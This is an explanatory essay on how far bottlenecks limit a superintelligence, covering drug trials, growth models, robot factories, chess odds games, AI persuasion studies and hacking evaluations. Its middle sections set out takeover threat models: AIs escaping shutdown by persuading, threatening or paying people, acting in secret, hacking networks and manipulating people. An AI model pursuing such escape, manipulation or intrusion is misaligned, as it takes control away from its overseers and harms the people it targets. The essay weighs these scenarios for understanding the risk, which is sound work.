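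AI models already read and write 10 to 100 times as fast as people, according to Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. To a mind running at 100 times human speed, a three-day wait for a cell culture would feel like ten months, and a two-year clinical trial like two centuries. The mind could plan its next experiment thoroughly in the meantime, but it would not get the result any earlier.

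### A ten-year drug programme

In 1967 Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, argued that speeding up one part of a job helps only in proportion to the time that part used to take. If a fraction p of the job becomes s times as fast, the speed-up of the whole job is

1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a new drug takes ten years to develop, with three years spent on research and design and seven on clinical trials that nobody can shorten. Then p is 0.3.

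| Speed of thinking | Research and design | Trials | Total | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 3 years | 7 years | 10 years | 1 |
| 10 times human | 0.3 years | 7 years | 7.3 years | 1.37 |
| 100 times human | 0.03 years | 7 years | 7.03 years | 1.42 |
| Infinitely fast | 0 | 7 years | 7 years | 1.43 |

The first tenfold increase in thinking speed saves 2.7 years. Everything beyond it saves less than four months.

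Amdahl's law limits how soon one job can finish, but a superintelligence could still get more jobs done by running a thousand drug programmes side by side, if it had enough laboratories and patients. It could also choose better drugs to test. Only about 10% of drugs that enter clinical trials succeed. If better design raised that to 50%, the same number of trials would produce five times as many medicines, though each would still take seven years.

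The seven years may not be fixed either. Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. The number of patients needed to detect an effect does fall with the square of its size, so a drug with five times the effect needs about a twenty-fifth as many. The first Covid vaccines worked very well against a common disease, and regulators authorised them less than a year after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. But even if a drug works very well, a short trial cannot reveal side effects that take ten years to appear. Amodei also concedes that if researchers doubled the human lifespan within a decade, they might not know it yet.

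### Amodei's five factors

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei asked what holds progress back once intelligence is plentiful. An air force with too few planes gains nothing from more pilots, and he thinks intelligence can run into the same problem. He listed five factors:

| Factor | Amodei's example |
|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Experiments on cells and animals take a certain time, and many have to follow one another. |
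| Need for data | Particle physicists have many theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them. |
| Intrinsic complexity | Even a very powerful AI could predict a chaotic system only slightly further ahead than today's computers. |
| Constraints from humans | The law requires clinical trials, and people are slow to change their habits. |
| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light, and a chip can hold only so many transistors. |

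Amodei imagined millions of copies of an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, which he called a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He guessed that they would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. He rejected both the idea that they would transform the world within days and the idea that they would add very little.

The guess rests on Amodei's estimate that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or altering living things, drives more than half of all progress in biology. The same few researchers often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or long experiments. He adds that many discoveries do not depend on one another, so researchers could work on them in parallel, and that some could have come much earlier. For example, biologists had known since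 the 1980s of CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, but took 25 years to turn it into a tool for editing genes.

The history of CRISPR supports Amodei's argument less well than he suggests. Biologists had to sequence many bacteria and viruses before anyone could notice that the two shared stretches of DNA. An experiment in 2007 then confirmed that CRISPR protects bacteria from viruses, but researchers did not identify a molecule that the best-known version needs in order to cut DNA until 2011. A year later, researchers first demonstrated CRISPR as a programmable tool. Better thinkers would surely have saved some of the 25 years, but part of the delay came from experiments that had to be done in sequence.

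Amodei does allow for such sequences. He is very sceptical that anyone could fit 100 years of progress into one year, because too many experiments and new instruments would have to work the first time. He is more open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, since that would leave time for several rounds of experiments, each with a huge number running at once.

A commenter on a LessWrong discussion of Dario Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* thought Amodei was too cautious. The commenter did not see how anyone could be confident that there is no way to speed up or get around most of these bottlenecks. Amodei partly agrees, since he expects intelligence to find ways around many of them over time. But neither of them can say how long that would take, and the forecast depends on it.

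The human constraints differ from the other four because an AI could ignore them. Amodei assumes an AI that would not want to break laws or harm people. An AI willing to do so could skip the approvals that slow down drug companies, but it would still have to wait for cells to grow.

Amodei has kept to this middle position. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, his January 2026 essay on the dangers of AI, he wrote that the AI he had described could be as little as one or two years away, though it might take much longer. A month later he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI would spread through the economy much faster than earlier technologies, but not instantly.

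### Ways to wait less

Running experiments in parallel saves time but can require many more of them. Suppose a project needs five experiments in a row, and each has ten possible results that call for different next steps. A researcher could run every possible follow-up at the same time, but that would take 11,111 experiments instead of five. A superintelligence whose theories could rule out eight of the ten results in advance at each step would need only 31. Better prediction therefore makes parallel work more practical, and serial bottlenecks, steps that have to wait for earlier ones, slow research most where theory is weakest.

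Simulation can replace some experiments, but an accurate simulation may be slower than the real thing. Anton 3, a supercomputer that D. E. Shaw Research designed for simulating molecules, simulates roughly 200 microseconds of a small protein's motion a day. At that rate, simulating one second would take about 14 years. AlphaFold avoids this problem by predicting a protein's folded shape without following its motion, but it was trained on structures that experimenters had already measured. A superintelligence might find many more shortcuts of this kind, but it would also need to check that those for a whole human body work.

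Better measurements can shorten the wait too. A trial of an anti-ageing drug might take decades if researchers have to count deaths. With a blood test that reliably showed how fast a person was ageing, they might learn within months whether the drug was working. Amodei considers such a measure perhaps the most important thing missing from research on ageing. Researchers would still have to confirm that the test predicts how long people live, though records and stored samples from older studies could help.

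### Weak links in the economy

Economists apply similar reasoning to whole economies. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, treat tasks as links in a chain, so that the scarcest task holds back total output. If Y₁, Y₂ and so on are the amounts of each task that people and machines complete, total output is

Y = (Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + Y₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …)^(σ/(σ−1))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential. Even infinite amounts of the other tasks can't raise output above the amount of the remaining one. When σ is 0.5, the formula becomes Y = 1/(1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂ + …). This is Amdahl's law again, with 1/Y₁ as the time the first task takes.

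*Past Automation and Future AI* (Markus' Academy, 2026), a summary of a talk by the two economists, applies this to software, which makes up about 2% of the American economy. An infinite supply of software would make Americans only about 2% richer, because everything else would be as scarce as before.

Jones and Tonetti fitted a more detailed model to American data. They estimate that if businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, 87% of the productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. If AI continues the historical pattern, the model predicts economic growth of only 2.5% a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, where automation has been fast, growth explodes around 2060, but only when machines take over the last essential tasks. These numbers are preliminary. To measure which tasks businesses had automated in each year, the economists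 asked ChatGPT, a method they call "heroic".

In *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), Conversable Economist finds Jones's arguments persuasive, partly because Jones accepts that AI will keep improving rapidly. Bayesian Investor is not persuaded in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026). Growth reaches 13% a year by 2040 in the fastest scenario of Jones's model, but Bayesian Investor expects at least 30%, because he thinks automation will come sooner than Jones is willing to imagine. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), Coey also attributes most of the disagreement to how seriously each side takes weak links.

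The pace of past automation is a reasonable guide to the next few years, but a poor guide to a superintelligence. By definition, such a machine would outperform people at virtually every cognitive task, so the remaining bottlenecks would be almost entirely physical work, waiting, and tasks that the law or customers reserve for humans. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the last bottleneck is checking, and that even if AI did 99% of the work, the 1% that consists of essential human oversight would prevent runaway growth. Under Amdahl's law, though, a job in which people do only 1% of the work could go up to 100 times as fast, and an economy moving at anything like that speed would be unrecognisable.

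### Robots that build robots

Physical work would slow an AI down only as long as machines can't do it. Binder (2026) argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that an AI able to do every remote job could also control robots, and that robots would be cheap. If a robot costs $30,000 and replaces workers who earn $30 an hour, it pays for itself after 1,000 hours, or six weeks of working around the clock. Robots could then build more robots, along with the factories and power stations they need.

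To estimate how fast such an economy could grow, Binder used the American government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He applied John von Neumann's method for calculating the fastest rate at which an economy that makes all its own inputs can expand. He estimated that output would double about once a year, or in well under two years allowing for construction delays. Ten doublings would multiply output about a thousandfold.

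The automated economy could grow so much faster than today's because it would reinvest nearly all its output. People now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and extra factories would be of little use without extra workers. If the automated economy reinvested only half its output, it would double every 20 months. Without fossil fuels, the doubling time would be closer to two years than one. Binder's estimate is cautious in one respect, because it assumes no new technology beyond the AI itself.

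The boom would also start slowly, because there are few robots today and few machines for making them. Binder expects total production to take several years to double after human-level AI arrives. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in the next two.

Binder also answers the argument about weak links. If machines can do 19 tasks out of 20, the workers they replace can move to the twentieth, so production can grow 20-fold before labour runs short. By then, he thinks, somebody will probably have automated the last task too. But 20-fold growth is only a little over four doublings. At his fastest rate, that leaves about four years to retrain most of the workforce and solve the hardest problem in automation. His case is strong if most people can learn the last task quickly, but weaker if the task takes years of training, as repairing chip-making equipment does.

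Binder and the economists also measure different things. Binder counts physical output and explicitly does not convert it into GDP, whereas Jones and Tonetti count total income, much of which comes from services such as childcare. Both could be right if factories multiply while the services that people value most remain scarce. Physical output is the more useful measure for judging military power.

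Binder's figure depends most on the assumption that robots can do all the necessary work without people, which no industry has yet shown. He argues that regulation would slow the build-out but not stop it, because any country that allowed the robots would soon be much richer than its rivals. In Forethought's interview *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth*, he says growth would be fast even under heavy regulation.

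### Where AI has already sped up work

The largest gains so far have come where results can be checked quickly. Genewein and colleagues mention that AI translated the roughly 500,000 lines of code in Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, into another programming language in under two weeks. A programmer can check the translation by running the old and new versions on the same tests. In mathematics, AI has produced hundreds of manuscripts in a single batch, many with proofs that a computer can check.

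AI tools have increased software releases much less than they have increased the amount of code written. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 software developers as they adopted these tools. Autocomplete raised the number of code changes that developers submitted by 40%. The cumulative increase was 140% with interactive agents and 180% with agents that work on their own. According to MIT Sloan, this led to only 50% more projects and 30% more releases. Quartz (2026) reports an even wider gap, with 741% more lines of code and 20% more releases. The researchers also found moderately more new apps in four large app stores, but no increase in total use.

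Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between AI and human effort, well below the 0.5 that corresponds to Amdahl's law. If software development consisted only of writing code and everything else, their estimates would imply that unlimited code raises releases by only about 33%. This rough calculation assumes people keep doing everything else, but AI can also review and test code, and companies that redesign their work around it may do better. App use, which stayed flat, could be harder to raise because people have limited time to use apps.

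AI research should be among the easiest research to speed up, since most of its experiments run on computers. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) estimates that if AI did all of it, and no other bottleneck appeared, progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. The estimate relies on limited data and a simplified model. The biggest doubt is about computing power. Nobody knows whether useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest AI systems, but if they do, the available data suggest that an intelligence explosion can't happen. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that human researchers could remain a bottleneck if AI lacks "taste", the ability to judge which ideas are worth pursuing.

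The record in medicine so far looks much like the ten-year example. Insilico took about 18 months to go from choosing a target to choosing the molecule that became rentosertib, its drug for scarred lungs. It published a trial of 71 patients more than four years later, and larger trials still had to follow. In 2024 Madura Jayatunga and colleagues counted the trial results for drugs that AI had helped to discover. In the first phase, which mainly tests safety, 21 of 24 succeeded, well above the usual rate. In the second phase, which begins to test whether a drug works, 4 of 10 succeeded, about the usual rate. The numbers are small, but AI seems to have become better at designing safe molecules than at predicting which ones would cure a disease.

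In December 2025, the Japanese company Takeda reported that its psoriasis pill, zasocitinib, had succeeded in two late-stage trials. Researchers had found the drug with the help of physics simulations and machine learning. At the time, no regulator had approved a drug that AI had designed from scratch.

Automated laboratories can run far more experiments at once than people can. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that a robotic laboratory had tested more than 36,000 mixtures, designed by GPT-5, for making proteins without living cells. The best cut the cost of a protein by 40% compared with the previous record. The laboratory needed only six rounds because it tested thousands of mixtures in each, much as Amodei suggests. But these reactions finish within hours, and people still handled the chemicals.

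Such laboratories can also make mistakes quickly. In 2023, researchers in Berkeley reported that their A-Lab had made 41 new materials in 17 days with little human help. Other chemists re-examined the data and argued that none of the materials was new, partly because the software had wrongly analysed the X-ray measurements used to identify them.

All these delays affect people trying to build or cure something. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that weak links could make AI dangerous sooner even as they postpone its benefits, because breaking one link can stop a whole chain. His examples are attacks on the financial system or a virology laboratory by someone with an AI that is superhuman at software. Genewein and colleagues report that OpenAI's AI found nearly a thousand flaws in Linux, the operating system behind much of the internet. These flaws let someone with limited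 access to a computer take control of it. The AI also drafted repairs. Attackers can use such a flaw as soon as they find it and get into a machine, but defenders have to test each repair and install it on millions of computers.

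## How much power over people superior ability would bring

The limits on a superintelligence also apply to people. Sceptics sometimes argue from the limits to safety: a superintelligence could not do everything, so people could keep it in check. Those who expect danger usually reply with an argument that has three premises:

1. On the tasks that matter in a conflict, the hard limits lie well above human ability.
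2. To win a contest, one side has to be better than the other, but it does not have to be perfect.
3. A side with superior ability can use it to get whatever else it needs, such as money, equipment and allies.

If all three are true, a superintelligence could overpower humanity without breaking any law of physics or logic, though that doesn't tell us whether it would try.

### Whether people are already near the limit

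The first premise holds for some tasks and not for others. People can already play tic-tac-toe perfectly, and the best checkers players came close to perfect play without computers. Marion Tinsley lost fewer than ten serious games in over 40 years. When he played the program Chinook for the world championship in 1992, he won four games, lost two and drew 33. Chess leaves far more room to improve on human play. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* offers a bet that DeepMind's program AlphaZero would win 100 games before a team of all the world's grandmasters won one, even if the team had a day for each move.

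A commenter on that essay suggested extrapolating from tic-tac-toe to chess to Go, each of which allows richer strategy than the last. War, business and politics are richer still, so a superintelligence might have an even larger lead there. But battles and elections also depend on accidents that nobody can foresee, which reduces the possible lead.

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, argues that intelligence has no single scale for ranking minds, that a mind that does everything will do nothing as well as a specialist, and that humans may already be near the limit. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* quotes his challenge: "what evidence do we have that the limit is not us?"

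The essay replies that the danger does not depend on a single scale of ability. A machine would only have to be better than people at the skills used to predict and change the world, whatever those are, and could be worse at everything else. The human brain also has limits that a computer does not share. A baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, the brain has to run on what a person can eat, and its neurons would misfire at random if they were much smaller. Evolution also shaped the brain for getting along in groups, which sometimes rewards being likeable over being right.

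The neuroscientist Erik Hoel has restated Kelly's point about specialists as a "no free lunch" principle, that getting better at one kind of thinking makes a mind worse at others. In 1997 the mathematicians David Wolpert and William Macready proved something similar, that all search methods do equally well when averaged over every possible problem. But nearly all of those problems are patternless, unlike the real world. People who are good at one kind of mental task also tend to be good at others, which is the opposite of what a strict trade-off would produce.

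Kelly is more convincing when he says that ability is uneven. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong American amateur, won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, one of the world's best Go programs. Researchers had trained another program to look for KataGo's weaknesses, and Pelrine learned the trick it found, which would not have fooled most human players. A machine could therefore be far better than people on average and still lose to someone who knew where it was weak. A superintelligence would by definition have few such weaknesses, but people defending themselves would need only enough time to find one that mattered.

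### Chess with pieces missing

The second premise is obviously true when the two sides start out equal, but people would start with nearly all the factories, weapons and money. Chess provides a way to measure how far skill can make up for such a disadvantage, because the stronger player can start with pieces missing, which is called giving odds.

*To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* predicts that a grandmaster would easily beat AlphaZero if AlphaZero started without its queen. The paper estimates AlphaZero's Elo rating at about 3,500 and subtracts 2,000 for the missing queen, leaving 1,500. A lead of 400 Elo points means an expected score of about 91%, so a grandmaster rated 2,500, with a lead of 1,000, should score over 99%.

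Volunteers on the open-source engine Leela Chess Zero have since tried this. The project's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) reports that ordinary versions of the engine played much worse with more pieces missing, and sometimes played as if a missing bishop were still there. The prediction may therefore have been right about AlphaZero, which had only learned normal chess. But the volunteers also developed versions for playing at odds, partly by training them against a model of how people play. By December 2024, the engine was performing at a rating of between 2,000 and 2,700 without its queen, depending on how long the games lasted.

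The grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who helps run these engines, has published many of the results. His *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* summarises three matches against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players of fast chess. Leela Chess Zero has also published *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), which covers slow games against 17 strong players, and *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), which describes a contest in which the engine gave up its queen for a knight.

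| Engine's handicap | Opponent | Time for each player | Engine's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Nakamura | A few minutes | Won 14–2 |
| Rook | Nakamura | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Won 9.5–4.5 |
| Rook | Grandmasters in the world's top 50 | Mostly 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 39 wins, 11 draws, 9 losses |
| Rook | 17 players with an average rating of 2,166 | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |
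| Queen for a knight | Jeffery Xiong, a top grandmaster | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | Lost 14–20 |
| Queen | Nakamura | "Bullet" speed, usually about a minute | Drew the match |

International masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games against the queen-for-knight engine at the speed in the table, and only Xiong scored more than half. Even when the engine played without a queen, people found it hard to beat in bullet games. Kaufman, in *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators*, mentions a player, probably a strong grandmaster, who scored 20%. The highest score for anyone with at least ten games was almost 35%.

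The engine usually won by keeping the position complicated until its opponent made a mistake. In the slow games at rook odds, nobody won with an accuracy below 97%, a score based on comparing each move with the best one available. Some players lost with 90% to 92%. A large lead in resources is therefore less safe than it looks if the side with the lead must avoid errors for a long time.

Time to think helped people a great deal. The engine moved quickly in every game, but at rook odds its performance rating was 2,909 against grandmasters with three minutes and only 2,321 against players with an hour and a half. Kaufman estimates that in slow games an international master, rated about 2,400, would break even against it at rook odds, and a strong grandmaster, rated about 2,600, at knight odds. Practice helped too. Xiong lost more than he won on his first day. A commenter on *Some data from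 LeelaPieceOdds* lost his first games against the engine without its queen, then worked out how to play it, and had won more than half after some 70 games. In a real conflict people might get neither the time nor the rematches, but a machine might not get them either, and this engine had trained on a great many games before it met these players.

A large enough advantage in material still beats any amount of skill in chess. Another commenter, who had played about 15 ordinary games, beat the engine within about ten tries when it started without its bishops and knights. Draws are easier to get than wins, because the engine tends to accept a repetition of moves when it is far behind. This matters because people in a conflict with a superintelligence might only need to avoid losing.

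The many online games in *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* probably overstate the engine's strength slightly, since people tend to stop or choose a harder setting once they win regularly. The matches for prize money do not have this problem. They show that superior skill can make up for a surprisingly large disadvantage, but there is no known way to convert a country's army or power grid into an equivalent number of chess pieces. Chess also leaves out much of what decides real conflicts. Both players see the whole board, neither can change the rules or switch the other off, and neither can gain new pieces except by promoting a pawn.

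### Whether ability turns into resources

The third premise is about gaining new pieces. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that an AI that wanted power would be helpless without human cooperation, like a brain in a vat. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) collects weak points in the argument that superhuman AI threatens human survival. In AI Impacts' version, one is that power takes many forms, and greater competence may not win out over the others. Another is that companies also have their own goals and do things no individual can, yet few people regard them as a threat to human existence.

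In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares define intelligence as predicting the world and steering it. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* objects that these are different abilities. An economist can understand a market without directing it, and Google Maps can predict a traffic jam but not clear it. If intelligence includes steering by definition, the conclusion that a very intelligent machine would shape the world is already in the premise.

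The criticism of the definition is fair and applies to others too. AISafety.info's *AI can win a conflict against us* argues that intelligence confers a kind of power, but it defines intelligence to include any trait that helps in making effective decisions. Changing the definition doesn't remove the danger, though, if companies build machines that both predict and act. The review replies that language models only predict, and that the parts of AI "agents" that plan and act are ordinary, readable software. This reply is weak because the language model in today's agents does most of the planning and decides which actions to take.

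The review makes a better point about markets and societies, which would react to whatever a superintelligence did. As one actor among many, it could not predict all of their reactions, so it probably could not steer a civilisation precisely. But conquerors have succeeded without predicting everything their victims would do, and anyone who can pay can buy computers, land and labour on the market.

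In a chapter called "We'd Lose", Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence would defeat humanity. According to Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, they compare humanity to a cavalry regiment of 1825 facing a modern army. They expect a superintelligence, as a digital mind, to be fast and easy to copy. They also expect it to know science that people have not discovered and to use its first experiments to build faster laboratories.

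The comparison with the cavalry assumes the machine already has its weapons. A modern army would beat the regiment because of two centuries of science and industry, and a cleverer enemy with only the equipment of 1825 might well have lost. How quickly a superintelligence could close such a gap depends on how much it could shorten the necessary experiments and construction. Kraus adds that people could stop the takeover described in the book at each step. AI companies could guard their models better, biological laboratories could tighten their security, and simpler AI systems could read everything a more powerful one writes.

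Needing to act in secret would be a particular problem for the machine. If it had to take 100 steps unnoticed, with a 99% chance of success at each, it would complete them all only 37% of the time. If it could fail and try again, repeated attempts would favour it, because small advantages add up, as Branwen argued in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. A side with a 55% chance of winning each independent encounter has an 84% chance of winning most of 101 encounters and a more than 99.9% chance of winning most of 1,001. Much therefore depends on whether people would notice the first failure and act on it.

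In the Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, argues that AIs no smarter than people could defeat humanity through sheer numbers. He assumes that training the first human-level AI takes 10³⁰ operations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations a second. The computing power used in training could then run copies for a total of 10¹⁶ seconds, enough for about 300 million copies to run for a year each. That many copies would equal about 6% of the world's working-age population, and they could earn money to rent more computers.

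The number of copies depends heavily on the assumptions. If each copy needs 10¹⁵ operations a second, Carlsmith's figure for the brain, there would be 30 million. If training also took only 10²⁷ operations, there would be about 30,000, as many as a large company employs. These are only starting numbers, because developers could run more copies later on other hardware.

Karnofsky's argument about the number of AIs is a better answer to Pinker than any claim about their genius. People already give AI systems money to manage, code to write and machines to operate because it is profitable, so AIs might not have to fight for human cooperation. Karnofsky grants that people could switch off the servers, but expects a large population of AIs to find some that are safe from shutdown, for example by persuading, threatening or paying people to rent them. Once the AIs had machines to do their physical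 work, they would not have to rely, as a company does, on employees who can refuse, resign or report it to the police.

Karnofsky assumes, for the sake of argument, that the AIs would all work together against people. If they did, spreading them across many companies and governments would not help. Kraus thinks that billions of capable AI agents might exist by the time of the first superintelligence, and that many could be on the human side. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that nobody would know how to keep them on that side. This disagreement is about what goals the AIs would have, so knowing that they had superior ability would not settle it.

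### Six superpowers

Bostrom's 2014 book lists six "cognitive superpowers" that an AI could use to gain control. An AI might have only some of them at first, but could use those to acquire the rest.

| Superpower | What the AI could do |
|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Improve its own design, and so gain the other abilities |
| Strategizing | Make better plans than people, and avoid any attempt that people could detect and stop |
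| Social manipulation | Persuade people to help it |
| Hacking | Take over computers around the world |
| Technology research | Invent weapons or other tools that are cheap and quick to build |
| Economic productivity | Earn large sums for itself or its allies |

Researchers have tested current AI systems on persuasion and hacking with some care, and in both cases compared the results with human experts.

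### Persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people in Britain and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with an AI or a human, without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

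The human debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policies, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Many later returned for eight hours of coaching, where they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place.

| Persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
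|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average. Among participants who had opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

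The AI's lead seems to have come from volume. It wrote almost 300 words per message and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to about the debaters' length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters, and its conversations contained about 12 checkable claims, down from about 37. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and accurate claims worked no better than false ones. So there is no sign yet that AI chooses its words better than the best people do. But digital hardware makes an advantage in volume easy to increase. The median fundraiser had held about 10,000 conversations in their career, and 10,000 copies of an AI could together hold that many in a quarter of an hour.

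In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking to a professional fundraiser raised the average gift by about 7 pence, and talking to the AI raised it by about 21 pence.

These effects are much weaker than control over people. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human effect was no longer detectable, and neither was any effect on donations. The participants had volunteered for paid surveys, talked to strangers and risked no more than a pound, so the results don't show that an AI could persuade an engineer to break the law or a general to surrender. But an AI looking for allies could approach very many people and would need only a few to agree. It could keep talking to those who did, though nobody has tested whether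 repeated conversations make the effects last.

### Breaking into computers

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, measures a model's hacking ability by how long the tasks it can complete would take human experts. The institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, estimates that the length of task that leading models complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. The previous estimate, from November 2025, was eight months. Two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then did much better than either trend predicted.

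The institute estimated that an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. Mythos Preview succeeded every time on all six tasks that take eight hours or more, and GPT-5.5 did so on five of them. The tests could no longer show where these models would start to fail.

The institute also lets models attack simulated company networks from start to finish. Mythos Preview completed a 32-step simulation in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview also completed a second simulation, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts. These results contradict Reason's claim that such systems can predict but not act, because each attack required a long series of actions in which later steps built on earlier ones.

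The simulated networks were small, though, and the model started with access to them. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* notes that nothing was actively defending the first one. In a real company, software and staff might notice the intruder and cut it off, so an attacker that succeeds 6 times in 10 on an undefended network could succeed far less often. The institute is now adding active defences to its tests. Defenders can also use the same models. The estimates for long tasks rest on only six examples, and the institute had timed human experts on few of them.

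## How arguments by analogy work, and what they do to opinion

People on both sides of the argument about a contest with a superintelligence use comparisons. Yudkowsky and Soares compared humanity to a cavalry regiment facing a modern army, and Pinker compared an AI without human helpers to a brain in a vat. Such comparisons explain a claim quickly but may not give a reason to believe it. Philosophers have worked out ways to check whether they do.

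### The parts of an analogy

An analogy compares a familiar thing, the source, with a less familiar one, the target. The psychologist Dedre Gentner describes it as a likeness in relations, and explains in *Analogy* (2025) that the things themselves need not be similar. A heart looks nothing like a water pump, but both push liquid through tubes. To argue by analogy is to conclude from the known similarities that the target shares some other feature of the source.

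In 1785 the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid argued that it was "not unreasonable" to think other planets might be home to living creatures because, like the Earth, they orbit the Sun and get light from it, and some spin on an axis and have moons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) applies Reid's argument to Mars and explains three terms that John Maynard Keynes introduced in 1921 and Mary Hesse later developed. The positive analogy consists of the known similarities, such as the orbit and the spin. The negative analogy consists of the known differences, such as Mars having very thin air and almost no liquid water on its surface. The neutral analogy consists of features of the Earth that Mars may or may not share, including life.

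Counting similarities is a poor way to judge an argument by analogy. John Stuart Mill thought that if two things agree in nine known properties out of ten, they have a 90% chance of agreeing in the next one. But the count depends on how someone divides up the properties, and people who want the conclusion to be true tend to list similarities while their critics list differences.

The philosopher Paul Bartha proposed a better test in 2010. The shared features must be clearly linked to the conclusion in the source, and no known difference may break that link in the target. Reid's argument fails both parts of this test. The Moon travels around the Sun with the Earth, gets the same sunlight and spins, yet it is lifeless, so these features are not enough to produce life. And all known life needs liquid water, which the surface of Mars lacks.

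A later argument is stronger. Microbes live in the ice-covered lakes of Antarctica, so simple life might also have existed on Mars more than three billion years ago, when it had lakes. The microbes depend on the feature the two places share, liquid water in a cold place. Mars is now frozen, which makes it more like Antarctica in one respect, but cold makes life harder, so this extra similarity weakens the argument. Even the argument from ancient lakes shows only that ancient life on Mars is worth looking for. The Antarctic microbes descend from life that began elsewhere, so we can't infer from their survival how often life begins.

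The link does not have to be a known cause. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with laboratory electricity. He knew that metal points attract laboratory electricity, and guessed that they would attract lightning too. He wrote "Let the experiment be made", and in 1752 French experimenters made it and found he was right. Nobody can run that kind of test on a superintelligence before one exists, so an analogy about it depends much more on understanding why the thing it is compared to behaves as it does.

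*Analogy Bank for AI Safety*, a collection of comparisons for people who explain AI risk, gives the example that AI, like cigarettes, might do more harm than good, so governments should regulate it as they regulate cigarettes. The case for regulating cigarettes rests on strong evidence that they kill smokers. The argument about AI would need evidence of comparable harm, and anyone who had that evidence would have little need for the comparison with cigarettes.

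### Illustration, possibility and likelihood

People use analogies to illustrate an idea, to show that something is possible, or to give evidence that it is likely. Illustration requires the least similarity between the things compared. Vinge's example of a dog's mind running at high speed makes the difference between faster and better thinking easy to grasp, whether or not AI resembles a dog.

One real case with the relevant features is enough to show that something is possible. Bacteria prove that self-copying molecular machines can exist, but they don't show how likely an AI is to build new ones.

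Estimating how likely an outcome is requires finding all the relevant cases and counting how often it happened. This is hard for superintelligence because people disagree about which cases are relevant. One possible comparison is with earlier new technologies, none of which has wiped out humanity, although people could not have observed a case where one did. Another is with meetings between societies with very unequal technology, many of which ended in conquest. These comparisons suggest very different odds, and most of the disagreement is about which one to use.

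### Barnett's objection and the replies

In 2024 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett criticised most of the analogies that people use to explain the risks of AI. He listed ten examples, including comparisons to an alien species, an octopus, an engineered virus and nuclear weapons. In his view these comparisons establish almost nothing about how real AI systems will behave, but they give listeners the impression that somebody has a detailed model.

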